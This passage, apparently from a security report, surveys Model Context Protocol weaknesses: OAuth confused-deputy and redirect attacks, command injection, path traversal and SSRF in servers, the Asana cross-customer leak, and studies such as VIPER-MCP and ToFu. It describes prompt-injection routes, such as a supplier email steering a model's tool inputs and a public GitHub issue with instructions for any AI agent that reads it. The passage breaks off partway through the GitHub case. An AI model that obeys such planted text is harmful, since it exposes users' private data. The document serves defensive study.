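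This works less well for desktop applications, which usually receive the code at a "localhost" address on the user's machine, where any other program on the machine can also listen. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that a malicious program can cite the real application's document, wait at a localhost address, and collect the code when the user approves. The user sees the correct name. The maintainers have suggested that the application's developer could sign a short statement vouching for each copy, or that the operating system could confirm that the program is genuine, but the operating system check is still only a future direction.

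The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, which means new software should not use it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration will stay in the standard until at least July 2027.

The same revision addressed "mix-up" attacks. A client deals with many login servers over time, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to trick the client into sending the attacker a code that an honest server issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the client sends its secret along with the code. Under the new rules, the client records which login server it chose and compares this with the name in the reply before sending anything. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends, rather than requires, that login servers include their name. If an honest server leaves it out and hasn't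 announced that it supports the check, the client proceeds without checking. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents these changes as a clarification of which parties trust each other. That seems fair, since most of them make explicit what a careful developer might already have assumed. But the new rules don't change servers that are already running, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers from the first year probably rely on assumptions the specification has since dropped. Authorisation as a whole also remains optional.

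### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. MCP servers are at risk because they often have access to a user's account on another service and accept requests from clients they have little information about.

Suppose the email server lets clients register dynamically. When it contacts the mail provider, though, it always uses the same client ID, because the provider knows it as a single application. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

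1. The salesperson connects the desktop application to the email server. The mail provider asks whether the email server may read the inbox, and the salesperson agrees. The provider stores a cookie in the browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the email server, giving a redirect address on the attacker's own website.
3. The attacker sends the salesperson a link that starts a login for this new client.
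4. The salesperson clicks on it. The email server forwards the browser to the mail provider, using its usual client ID.
5. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page, since the salesperson has already approved the email server.
6. The email server completes the login and sends its own authorisation code to the attacker's website.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now read the salesperson's mail through the email server.

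The salesperson may notice only a page that loads and redirects. The mail provider worked correctly, because the salesperson had approved the email server. The email server wrongly treated approval for one of its clients as approval for all of them. PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the attacker started the login.

The attack works only if the server uses one fixed client ID with the provider, the server allows dynamic registration, the provider remembers earlier consent, and the server doesn't ask for consent separately for each client. The last condition is the easiest for the server's developer to change. The specification requires such a server to show its own consent page before forwarding the browser to the provider. The page must name the client, list the permissions and show where the code will go. The server must also record which clients each user has approved.

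The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) classes ordinary token theft as a conventional threat, but lists this form of the confused deputy among known threats that MCP changes or makes worse. The distinction is reasonable because a traditional web application rarely lets strangers register new clients that share its access to another service, whereas an MCP server that followed the March 2025 recommendations might.

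### Why the specification forbids token passthrough

Developers can avoid the second login with token passthrough, where the email server accepts a token that the mail provider issued and forwards it to the provider unchanged. This requires less code, and the email server doesn't have to store any tokens, but the specification forbids it.

The main problem is that the email server can no longer distinguish tokens issued for it from other tokens. Suppose the salesperson also uses a scheduling application that has its own token from the mail provider, and an attacker steals that token. If the email server passes tokens through, the attacker can use the stolen one to run any of the server's tools that the token's permissions allow. A server that accepts only tokens issued for it would reject the request.

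Passing a stolen token through the email server sometimes gains an attacker little over using it directly with the mail provider. But it can help if the provider applies different limits to different applications, or trusts requests from the server's address more than requests from elsewhere. Passthrough also makes it harder for investigators to work out who did what, because the provider's logs may attribute the requests to the scheduling application or to the email server, and the email server may be unable to tell its own clients apart.

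The correct design uses two tokens. The client has one that works only at the email server, and the email server has another that works only at the mail provider. A thief who steals the client's token can't use it with the provider, and the email server can limit what each client does. However, the email server now stores provider tokens for all its users, which makes it a more valuable target. The specification allows this but requires secure storage. The operator of a server with many users should treat the token store as at least as sensitive as the data the tokens give access to.

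### Flaws in 119 servers that use OAuth

A server that uses OAuth can still perform the checks incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 such servers and confirmed at least one flaw in each.

The researchers connected a standard coding assistant, Visual Studio Code's Copilot, to each server and recorded the traffic. Their software reconstructed each login from the separate messages, checked it for missing protections, and then sent altered requests to see whether the login server would accept them. For example, it tried to register a client with an unsuitable redirect address. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching any real user's data.

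| Flaw | Servers affected |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| The login server doesn't insist on PKCE, or accepts a weak form | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 |
| The login server accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The login server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 |
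| The first login uses PKCE but the second, to the outside service, doesn't | 12 |
| An attacker can alter the return address carried through the second login | 7 |
| An authorisation code works more than once | 6 |
| The state value is missing or easy to guess | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, slightly more than the paper's total of 325. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

The most common flaw allows a simple attack. An attacker registers a client under a trustworthy name, with a redirect address on the attacker's website, and receives a genuine client ID. The attacker then sends the victim a login link containing that ID. The link leads to the real login server, so the web address looks right. If the victim logs in and approves, the login server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. One affected server gave coding assistants access to a company's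 error reports. Seven of the nine CVE numbers the researchers obtained were for this type of flaw.

This attack requires the victim to approve the request on the consent page, which the confused deputy attack skips. Whether the victim notices something is wrong therefore depends largely on what the page shows. In 72 of the servers, the page didn't show the redirect address, which is often the only visible sign of the attack.

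It's debatable whether this is a flaw in each server or in dynamic registration itself. The March 2025 rules allowed any encrypted web address as a redirect address, and dynamic registration was designed to admit clients the server had never encountered, so a server could follow the rules and still appear in the table. Zhou and colleagues recommend that login servers accept only approved patterns of redirect address. That would stop the attack, but it would also shut out legitimate web-based clients until someone approved them, the inconvenience dynamic registration was meant to remove. Client ID Metadata Documents are a better compromise because the login server can at least judge a client by its domain.

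The second most common flaw concerns PKCE. A login server should reject any login without a hashed secret and should not offer the "plain" method, in which the client sends the secret itself. The affected servers either let the client omit the hash or accepted the plain method. Suppose the desktop application sends no hash and a malicious program on the salesperson's laptop intercepts the authorisation code. The login server has no hash to check, so the program can exchange the code for a token. If the application had sent a hash, the program couldn't exchange the code without the original secret.

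The paper describes a document-management server that neither required PKCE nor checked redirect addresses. An attacker could write a login link that omitted the hash and sent the code to the attacker's website once the victim logged in. The researchers say the attacker could use the stolen code because PKCE was missing. However, an attacker who writes the whole link could include a hash of their own secret, so the unchecked redirect address was probably the more serious flaw. PKCE matters more when an attacker intercepts a login that the real client began.

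Of the 119 servers, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in how they registered or recognised clients, but this rate may not apply to OAuth servers in general. The researchers kept only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, the riskiest method, because testing the others would have required registering with each one by hand. They also dropped servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls. The sample therefore leaves out many servers that were probably better protected, and the study didn't measure how common registration flaws are among the other 1,310 OAuth servers.

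The PKCE result depends less on how the servers were selected, but it too describes only these 119 servers. Poor OAuth security is also not unique to MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Finding at least one flaw in every MCP server is therefore weaker evidence of a problem specific to MCP than it first appears. In OAuch, tests could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% for the MCP servers. This suggests that MCP servers are somewhat worse than usual, though the two studies chose their samples differently.

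### What revoking a stolen token does and does not undo

Once someone discovers a theft, the owner can revoke the credential, so the issuer stops accepting it, and then create a replacement. Creating a new key without revoking the old one does not stop the thief. Neither does deleting a leaked key from a public file, since the thief may already have a copy.

Owners often fail to take this step. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. A permanent key can therefore remain dangerous for years after it leaks. An access token that expires after an hour limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft.

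The owner also has to revoke the right credential. If a thief has the refresh token, they can use it to replace a revoked access token. The specification requires login servers to replace a desktop application's refresh token each time it is used, which makes a stolen copy harder to keep using. Some servers check an access token's signature and expiry date without checking its current status with the login server, so a revoked token may work until it expires.

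When there are two logins, revoking one token may leave the other valid. If the salesperson cancels the desktop application's token, the email server still has its own token from the mail provider. If the salesperson withdraws the email server's permission at the mail provider, the email server should also stop accepting the desktop application's token, but only if the server's developer followed the March 2025 rule about checking. The safest response is to cancel both tokens and remove any client the salesperson doesn't recognise.

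Dhamsania advises against loading a credential once at start-up, arguing that a token held in a running program's memory can't be meaningfully revoked. This overstates the problem, because a copy in memory stops working once the issuer rejects it. The practical difficulty is replacing the credential, since a server that reads it only at start-up will fail when the old one stops working and won't pick up the new one until somebody restarts it. This gives operators a reason to put off revoking.

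Revocation affects only future requests. It can't recover mail the thief has already copied or undo messages sent and account changes made in the user's name. It also doesn't cancel other credentials the thief found, such as a database password in an old email, which may open unrelated services. The owner has to find and replace each of these credentials separately, using logs that may not show what the thief read.

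## Injection, path traversal and forged requests in server code, from spring 2025

A server can check every credential correctly and still do what an attacker wants, because a valid token doesn't make the tool inputs sent with it safe. The model writes those inputs, and they may be influenced by an attacker's email that the model has just read.

What happens next depends on the server's code. Three flaws that are familiar from other software can turn a bad input into serious harm:

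- Command injection: input that the developer meant as data runs as an operating-system command.
- Path traversal: a file request escapes the folder that should confine it.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): an outsider chooses which addresses the server contacts, including internal ones.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and, as of February 2026, had confirmed that 24 of them concerned MCP. Most of the 24 involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution.

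### Why servers trust inputs from a model

Each tool defines an input format, and software can automatically check that a call matches it. This check offers little protection because the format often requires only that an input be text, so a harmful file name passes. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIPER-MCP* that the specification standardises the format of a call but leaves the agent to choose safe values.

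Developers write an MCP tool much like any other function, and most functions receive their inputs from other parts of the same program. Although a tool's inputs arrive through the user's own application, they deserve as much suspicion as the inputs to a web form, which developers expect strangers to fill in.

In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin describes how hosts and servers mistakenly trust each other. The host trusts the server to keep its tools within proper limits, and the server assumes that an authorised host has vetted the inputs. Mohiuddin proposes requiring servers to treat every input as untrusted. He submitted the paper as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Such drafts have no official standing, and this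 version expired on December 3, 2026.

An attacker may be able to run a tool just by getting the model to repeat text. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) wrote a tool call in the format that an agent framework recognises and asked the model to repeat it. The framework treated the repeated text as a real call and ran the tool with the inputs they chose. This worked in all six frameworks they tried.

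Models sometimes hinder these attacks. When Sun and colleagues attacked a Git tool in a server called context-sync, the model kept neutralising the punctuation that made the input dangerous, so the attack took eight rounds of rewording. This protection is a side effect of how models write inputs. A server can't depend on it, because an attacker can keep trying and the next model may behave differently.

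### Command injection

Many tools work by running another program, such as Git or a file converter. The easiest way is to insert the tool's input into a text command and pass it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In a shell, some punctuation marks can end one command and start another. If the input contains such a mark followed by a second command, the shell runs both with the server's permissions.

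Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer, had a file-writing tool whose description didn't indicate that it used a shell. The server inserted the requested file path into a shell command that ran with full administrator rights. Sun and colleagues showed that a crafted path could give an attacker control of the container, the isolated environment in which Bytebot runs. The container should limit the damage to its own contents.

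The best-known case, mcp-remote, has the same flaw, but the hostile input comes from a server rather than a model. Some hosts could originally start only local servers, so they could run mcp-remote as if it were one, and it would relay messages to and from a remote server. It had over 437,000 downloads by July 2025, according to RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025).

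JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine:

1. The user adds the server's address to the host's configuration file, and the host starts mcp-remote.
2. mcp-remote contacts the server, which asks for a login and supplies the address of the login page.
3. mcp-remote tries to open that address in the user's browser.
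4. On Windows, it does this through a shell called PowerShell. If the address contains a command, PowerShell runs it.

The attack happens on connection, without the user logging in or the model calling a tool, so asking the user to approve each tool call would not prevent it. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had only limited control over the options passed to them. Users of an honest server could also be at risk if their connection was unencrypted, because an attacker on the same local network could alter the server's reply.

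The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scores 9.6 out of 10 for severity. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. JFrog describes it as the first real-world case in which connecting to an untrusted remote MCP server led to full remote code execution on the client's machine. The host also starts local programs from a configuration file, which is a separate issue that came under dispute in April 2026.

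The most reliable fix for command injection is to avoid the shell. The server passes the program's name and each input as separate items in a list, so nothing interprets the punctuation. Sun and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three types of fix they observed in MCP servers. Filtering out dangerous inputs is harder because the developer has to anticipate all of them. In mcp-remote, for instance, requiring an ordinary web address would not have been enough, since JFrog found that PowerShell would also run a simple command embedded in one.

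Even when a server passes inputs separately, the program that receives them may interpret one as an option, a smaller problem known as argument injection. Anthropic's official Git server had a flaw of this type, CVE-2025-68144, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. A server should also check that each input is the kind of value the program expects, such as the name of an existing branch.

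### Path traversal

A file's path lists the folders that lead to it, and it can include steps up to a parent folder. Suppose the document server should open only files in the contracts folder, and it finds them by adding the requested name to that folder's path. A requested name that begins with several steps up leads out of the folder, perhaps to a file containing the salesperson's API keys. The operating system allows this because the server runs with the salesperson's permissions.

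Many servers check paths before opening files, but a check that compares only the beginning of the path may accept a folder called "contracts-private" when only the neighbouring folder "contracts" is allowed. It can also miss symbolic links, which point to a file or folder elsewhere.

Anthropic's Filesystem server should refuse requests for anything outside the folders the user allows. Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* describes how an attacker could get around this limit by putting a symbolic link to a protected file inside an allowed folder. The server approved the link because of its location, then read or changed the protected file. Version 0.6.3 fixed this.

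The attacker first needs to get a link into an allowed folder. It might arrive with a downloaded project, or another tool might create it. Reading outside the folder may expose keys and private documents, but writing there is usually worse, because the attacker can alter a script or settings file that the computer will later use. Glama therefore lists complete control of the machine as a possible result.

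Path traversal can also start from a web address. A server called lanhu-mcp manages messages about design projects, and one of its tools extracts a project number from a web address. The server used this value in a file path without checking that it was a number, so an attacker could replace it with steps up to other folders. Sun and colleagues found that the model usually changed the strange value to a normal number. They got the value through by placing it inside an otherwise valid web address and asking the model to diagnose why messages weren't loading. The model then displayed the file's contents as part of its diagnosis.

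The fix is to convert the path to its final form, following every link and every step up to a parent folder, and then check that the result is inside an allowed folder. The check must come last because any later change to the path can undo it. If an input should be a number, the server can reject everything else. Operators can also run the server under an account that has no access to other files, which limits the harm if the developer missed something.

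The official Git server also had a flaw, CVE-2025-68145, that let requests bypass its path check. The security company Cyata found it along with the argument injection, and TechRadar reports that fixes arrived in December.

### Server-side request forgery

Some tools fetch a page or document from a web address in their input. The server makes the request, so the request can reach anything the server's machine can reach. Suppose the company in the sales example has moved the document server to a cloud machine and added a tool that imports price lists from the web. Text in a supplier's email causes the model to import a list from the internal address where the machine gets its cloud credentials. The server fetches the credentials and returns them to the model as if they were a price list.

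An attacker still needs a way to get the credentials out, such as a tool that sends email. But the request can do damage by itself, for example if it makes an internal service delete or change something.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had a less obvious version of the flaw. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) explains that the software cleaned up its inputs but followed redirects, which are replies that send a program to another address, without checking where they led. An attacker could supply a path that made a legitimate web service redirect the software to an internal address. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0. When Google published it at the end of July 2026, a CISA assessment listed no known exploitation.

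SSRF is difficult to fix by looking at the text of an address. A web address usually contains a host name, which the internet's domain name system (DNS) translates into a numeric IP address. The server can't tell whether a destination is internal until it has done this translation, and even then the answer may change. Mohiuddin's draft covers the two best-known ways around a check, DNS rebinding and redirects:

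| What the server checks | How an attacker gets around it | Better check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text of the web address | Use a harmless-looking host name that translates to an internal IP address | Translate the name and check the IP address |
| The IP address, before connecting | Change the translation between the check and the connection (DNS rebinding) | Check the IP address at the moment of connection |
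| The first destination only | Redirect the server from an allowed address to an internal one | Refuse redirects, or check every new destination |

Developers have repeatedly shipped incomplete checks. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) describes a search server, mcp-searxng, that compared host names with a list of forbidden ones but never resolved them. Developers of a server for the open-data software CKAN tried to fix SSRF by filtering out IP addresses, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) reports that attackers could bypass the filter. On December 2, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed a flaw with a score of 9.2 in mcp-fetch-server. Judging by their names, the two faulty functions were meant to validate web addresses and the IP addresses behind them. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw, and OffSeq lists no known exploitation.

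Because these checks are easy to get wrong, operators should also restrict the server's network access through the operating system or container. A server that can't connect to the internal credential service can't leak that service's credentials, even if its code allows the request. If a tool needs only a few outside services, a short list of permitted hosts is safer than trying to list every forbidden one.

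### The same flaw in five organisations

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that fixed SSRF flaws after reports from Mohiuddin: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address it received. Weaviate restricted some of its settings to Google's own hosts, and DINUM's server for France's open-data platform had fetched web addresses supplied by other parties. Google has published a record of its flaw and credits Mohiuddin with finding it. Stanciuc's account of the other four is based mostly on what Mohiuddin wrote.

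In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural, caused by something about how people build MCP servers. He predicted that teams sharing no code or owner would make the same mistake. After the five fixes, he wrote that his argument had "stopped being a guess".

The five cases fit his prediction, but they would also fit a simpler explanation. SSRF is common in all kinds of web software because fetching an address without checking it takes less work than checking it. Unrelated teams were therefore likely to make this mistake whether or not MCP encouraged it. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in August 2026 attackers were exploiting an SSRF flaw in MLflow, a platform for developing AI models. *Otto Support*, a review of several MCP cases by the security company Bishop Fox, describes SSRF as an old web vulnerability "in new packaging".

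It would help to know how many servers Mohiuddin examined, because five flawed servers out of six would suggest a serious problem with MCP, while five out of several thousand would not. Even a high rate would need to be compared with the rate in other programs that fetch addresses for their users. A researcher could probably also find SSRF in ordinary web applications from five unrelated organisations.

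The JPMorgan case also complicates the argument, because developers working with the same protocol could clearly avoid the mistake. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, and one of the bank's two tools had a check. There could still be a structural cause that only makes the mistake more likely.

Mohiuddin argues, in part, that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements, but its login rules include many. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45609* describes a flaw in a security library for Spring AI, a framework for AI applications, as a failure to implement SSRF protections that MCP's security specifications require. Those protections cover addresses that a client fetches while logging in, but not addresses that a model gives to a tool, so his claim may be right if limited to tool inputs.

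The simpler explanation can account for the five cases. The better argument for a structural problem is that MCP passes a model's inputs to code whose developer may not expect them to be hostile. That argument would apply equally to command injection and path traversal, and it doesn't depend on how many organisations have made the same mistake.

### How common these flaws are

Three studies have tried to count flaws in MCP servers, using very different methods. Hasan and colleagues examined the code of 1,899 open-source servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that they found general security flaws in 7.2% of the servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. The 7.2% figure covers problems such as missing authentication as well as injection flaws. Ananto and colleagues describe the method as matching code and tool descriptions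 against known patterns.

This approach can cover many servers with little effort, but it can flag safe code that matches a dangerous pattern. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), an automatic scan of 14,353 servers flagged 152 (1.06%) for command injection. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 0.18%, or about 26 servers. Raw totals from AI reviewers need similar caution. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 flaws in about 19,000 repositories before a second agent checked its work.

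Sun and colleagues set a much higher standard of proof, counting a flaw only if the attack had a visible effect. They collected 39,884 repositories from GitHub and tested them in two stages with a program called VIPER-MCP. The program first traced how each tool's inputs moved through the code and looked for any that reached a shell, a file or a web request without a proper check. It then ran the server, connected an AI agent to it, and gave the agent a prompt intended to trigger the flaw. Software inside the server recorded what happened, and VIPER-MCP used this record to improve the prompt and try again.

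The scan confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, about one for every 376 repositories, and 67 of them have received CVE numbers. The true rate is probably higher, because VIPER-MCP can test only servers it can start, and some need outside services that weren't available. It also covers only command injection, path traversal and SSRF, and its total leaves out flaws that were already public.

In a separate test, VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of 130 servers known to be vulnerable, a miss rate of 7.7%. This makes the tool look slightly better than it is, because it had discovered 67 of those servers itself. The ten it missed had other types of flaw, such as SQL injection, so they must all have been among the 63 that other people discovered. It missed about 16% of those 63.

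### How ToFu tests a tool's description

Ananto and colleagues' program, ToFu, starts from what a tool promises. A tool's description might tell the model that it reads "a file within the workspace". The formal input is just text, but the description implies a security rule: the tool should never open a file outside the workspace. ToFu turns that rule into a test as follows:

1. It reads the tool's name, description and input format.
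2. A language model chooses suitable tests from a fixed collection of 74. A file path calls for different tests from a web address or a database query. For many of the tests, the model also states how the tool should respond to a bad input, such as by returning an error.
3. ToFu creates inputs that have the right format but break the rule, such as a path leading out of the workspace.
4. It calls the tool directly with these inputs and many variations of them, usually for 60 seconds.
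5. It reports a possible flaw if the tool performs a forbidden operation or accepts an input that it should have rejected.

Ordinary testing of this kind, called fuzzing, often looks for crashes. A tool that reads the wrong file may return its contents without any error, so a test that looks only for crashes would miss the flaw. ToFu can detect which files a Python server opens and which addresses it contacts. It can't do this inside JavaScript servers, so there it relies largely on the tool's reply.

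The language model helps choose the tests but doesn't decide whether a tool has failed. This makes the results easier to reproduce, although a poor choice of tests can miss a flaw. Running every test on every tool found 13 more real flaws, including five SSRF flaws in one server for WordPress, but also produced many more false alarms.

The researchers began with 13,875 records of MCP projects and ended with 273 servers. They excluded projects with fewer than ten stars on GitHub and those not written in Python or JavaScript. They also dropped many servers that wouldn't start or needed an account with another service. ToFu reported 508 possible flaws in the servers it ran. The researchers checked these by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 of the 273 servers. These affected 343 tools, because several tools can share the same faulty code.

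| Type of flaw | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Reflected output: the tool repeats hostile text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection: hostile text creates false entries in the server's records | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration: the tool sends out data it should keep private | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

About 43% of the servers therefore had at least one flaw, but this doesn't mean an attacker could take over 43% of them. Reflected output and log injection make up more than two-thirds of the flaws and are usually less serious than flaws that let an attacker run commands or read private files. Command injection, path traversal and SSRF together account for 74 flaws, or 29%.

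During testing, serious flaws led one server to delete files outside its workspace and another to close terminal sessions it hadn't opened. Ananto and colleagues cite these accidents as a reason to run such tests only in an isolated environment.

The sample may not represent MCP servers in general because it leaves out most servers that need an account, such as the customer-records and email servers in the sales example. Studies of public code also miss servers with unpublished code. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, or 16%, offered a remote address but neither a code repository nor a downloadable package.

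The three main studies are difficult to combine:

| Study | Servers or repositories | Method | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | Match code and descriptions against known patterns | General security flaws in 7.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | Trace inputs through code, then attack through an AI agent | 106 confirmed flaws |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | Send hostile inputs directly to running tools | 253 flaws in 118 servers |

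Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on their 273 servers, which confirmed one exploit in each of 11 servers, or 4%. Four of these were in tools designed to run code, so it's debatable whether they are flaws. Without them, the rate is still 2.6%, roughly ten times the rate of about 0.27% in the scan of 39,884 repositories. The larger scan counted only new flaws, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that many repositories in that scan were never fully tested.

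These results don't show whether MCP servers are less secure than other software. Neither VIPER-MCP nor ToFu was tried on similar programs outside MCP, and no published study appears to apply the same tests to both. A fair comparison would need web services of similar age and size that perform similar tasks. Any difference between ToFu's 43% and the rate from an ordinary security scan would mostly reflect different definitions of a flaw.

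### Why a flaw in code may not be exploitable

ToFu calls tools directly, so its results show what a tool does once it receives a hostile input. In a real deployment, the model must first read the attacker's text, choose the right tool and pass on the harmful part unchanged. The host may also prompt the user to approve the call. Even if the attack succeeds, the harm depends on what the server can access. For example, a path traversal flaw does little harm in a container that holds only public files.

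ToFu and VIPER-MCP both flagged SSRF in a server for the content system Directus. ToFu then sent the server hostile addresses, but VIPER-MCP's agent called the same tool with a harmless public address, so VIPER-MCP never confirmed an attack. In a server that searches for academic papers, ToFu observed a file request escaping its folder, but VIPER-MCP failed to exploit the flaw through its agent. These failures don't prove that either server is safe, because another model or a better prompt might have succeeded.

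VIPER-MCP shows that an agent can trigger a server flaw, but not how often an outsider could make it do so through a document or email. Even a confirmed exploit therefore doesn't establish the risk to a particular deployment. In the tests, the attacker could write directly to the agent and revise the prompt after seeing what happened inside the server. Someone who plants a line in a customer's support form has far less control and may never learn why an attack failed.

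The tool's purpose also matters. VIPER-MCP counted it as an exploit when its agent read a system file using a tool for running AppleScript, a macOS scripting language. ToFu didn't flag this because the tool's stated purpose is to run scripts. The same applies to Langflow's Python component. Such a tool may be dangerous to give to an agent, but better input checks won't fix it because its purpose is to run the caller's code. The operator has to restrict who can use the tool and what the code can access.

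Two security scanners can therefore disagree without either being faulty. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on running servers and, according to Ananto and colleagues, found wide disagreement. An operator who gets an alert should find out whether the scanner matched a pattern, observed a dangerous operation or completed an attack.

These flaws occur in servers on the internet. Padilla's reports on live servers included path traversal and SSRF aimed at cloud credential services. An attacker who can call such a server without logging in can send the hostile input directly, as ToFu does, without having to persuade a model.

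## Data breaches through working servers, from May 2025

Data can leak from an MCP server without anyone breaking in. A server with many customers may give one customer's data to another by mistake, even though both have logged in properly. An agent with permission to read private data may also pass it to an outsider whose instructions it has read and followed. In both cases the server treats every request as legitimate, so there may be no failed logins or rejected requests to alert the operator.

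### How a shared server keeps customers apart

A remote server usually handles many customers with one program, and often with one database. Suppose 200 companies use the customer-records server in the sales example. Their accounts are all in one table, and each row includes the owning company's ID. When the salesperson's agent looks up contracts due for renewal, the server has to restrict the search to rows with the salesperson's company ID. Without this restriction, the search returns every company's contracts.

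A login tells the server who is calling, but the code for each tool still has to check which records that caller may see. A developer who forgets this check in one of 30 tools may not notice, because if the test database holds only one company's data, the tool returns the right records with or without the check.

The server should also take the company ID from the caller's access token, which it can verify, rather than from the tool's inputs. The model writes those inputs, so a mistake or an injected instruction could put another company's ID there.

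Caching can undo a check that the developer wrote correctly. A cache stores recent answers so that the server doesn't have to repeat slow work. It can leak data as follows:

1. The salesperson's agent asks for all contracts due for renewal this month. The server checks the token, searches the right company's rows and saves the answer under the label "renewals this month".
2. A minute later, an agent at another company asks the same question.
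3. The server finds a saved answer with that label and returns it. It skips the database search, which is where the company check takes place.

The other company now has the salesperson's contracts. The developer can prevent this by including the company and the user's permissions in the saved answer's label, or by checking who owns the records before returning the answer. These leaks are hard to reproduce because they happen only when two customers make matching requests before the saved answer expires.

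Some databases also offer row-level security, in which the database applies its own rule about which rows each user may see, so one forgotten check in the server's code doesn't expose everyone's data. This works only if the database can identify the user the server is acting for, and it doesn't protect answers saved outside the database.

### Asana's June 2025 incident

Asana sells software that companies use to track projects and tasks. Its MCP server let customers search and use their Asana data from AI applications. A bug in the server could have shown them data from other organisations.

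UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes the notice that Asana sent to customers. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces the updates from Asana's status page. Together they give this timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 1 | Asana releases the server, apparently with the bug already in it |
| June 4 | Asana finds the bug and takes the server offline |
| June 5 | The status page announces "maintenance" |
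| June 16 | Asana notifies customers, and the status page mentions a bug for the first time |
| June 17 | The server comes back online |

The bug could therefore have exposed data for about 34 days, and customers waited another 12 days to hear about it. Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that roughly 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That figure probably counts customers who had used the server, rather than customers whose data someone else saw, because UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with at least one MCP user.

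UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data or that attackers had used the flaw. In its quarterly report for the period to July 2025, Asana still wrote only that the flaw "potentially" made some customers' data accessible to other users. No leak has been confirmed, but Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which suggests that it couldn't rule one out.

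The cause is also uncertain. Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, according to Lyons in The Register. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, blames incomplete enforcement of access controls between customers, which describes the result more than the cause. Adversa AI, a security company, describes a caching failure in which the server returned saved results without checking the customer again. Asana has not confirmed this.

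According to the notice, the exposed data was limited to projects, tasks and other items that an MCP user had permission to see. This would fit a cache, which could hold only what such users had already requested, or a server that confused one user's session with another's.

To prevent this kind of leak, the server should check, just before it replies, that each record belongs to the company in the caller's token. That check would catch both a missing filter and a badly labelled cache. It would not help if the server had attached the wrong user's identity to the request, so the server also needs to read the identity from the token on every request.

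Asana fixed the code and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. Customers could request logs for their own MCP users. These steps could not retrieve data that had already reached another organisation. A record returned by a server may remain in the host's conversation history, and the model may have copied it into a summary or an email. A user who sees only the summary might not realise that part of it came from another company.

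### How a public issue exposed private GitHub repositories

The other kind of leak can happen without a mix-up between customers. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) demonstrated it with the official MCP server for GitHub, a service where developers store code in repositories. Anyone on GitHub can report a bug in a public repository by opening an "issue". The repository's owner may have private repositories that outsiders can't see.

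The researchers set up a test account with one public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The data then took this path:

1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository and includes instructions for any AI agent that reads it.
2. The owner asks an agent to look at the repository's open issues.
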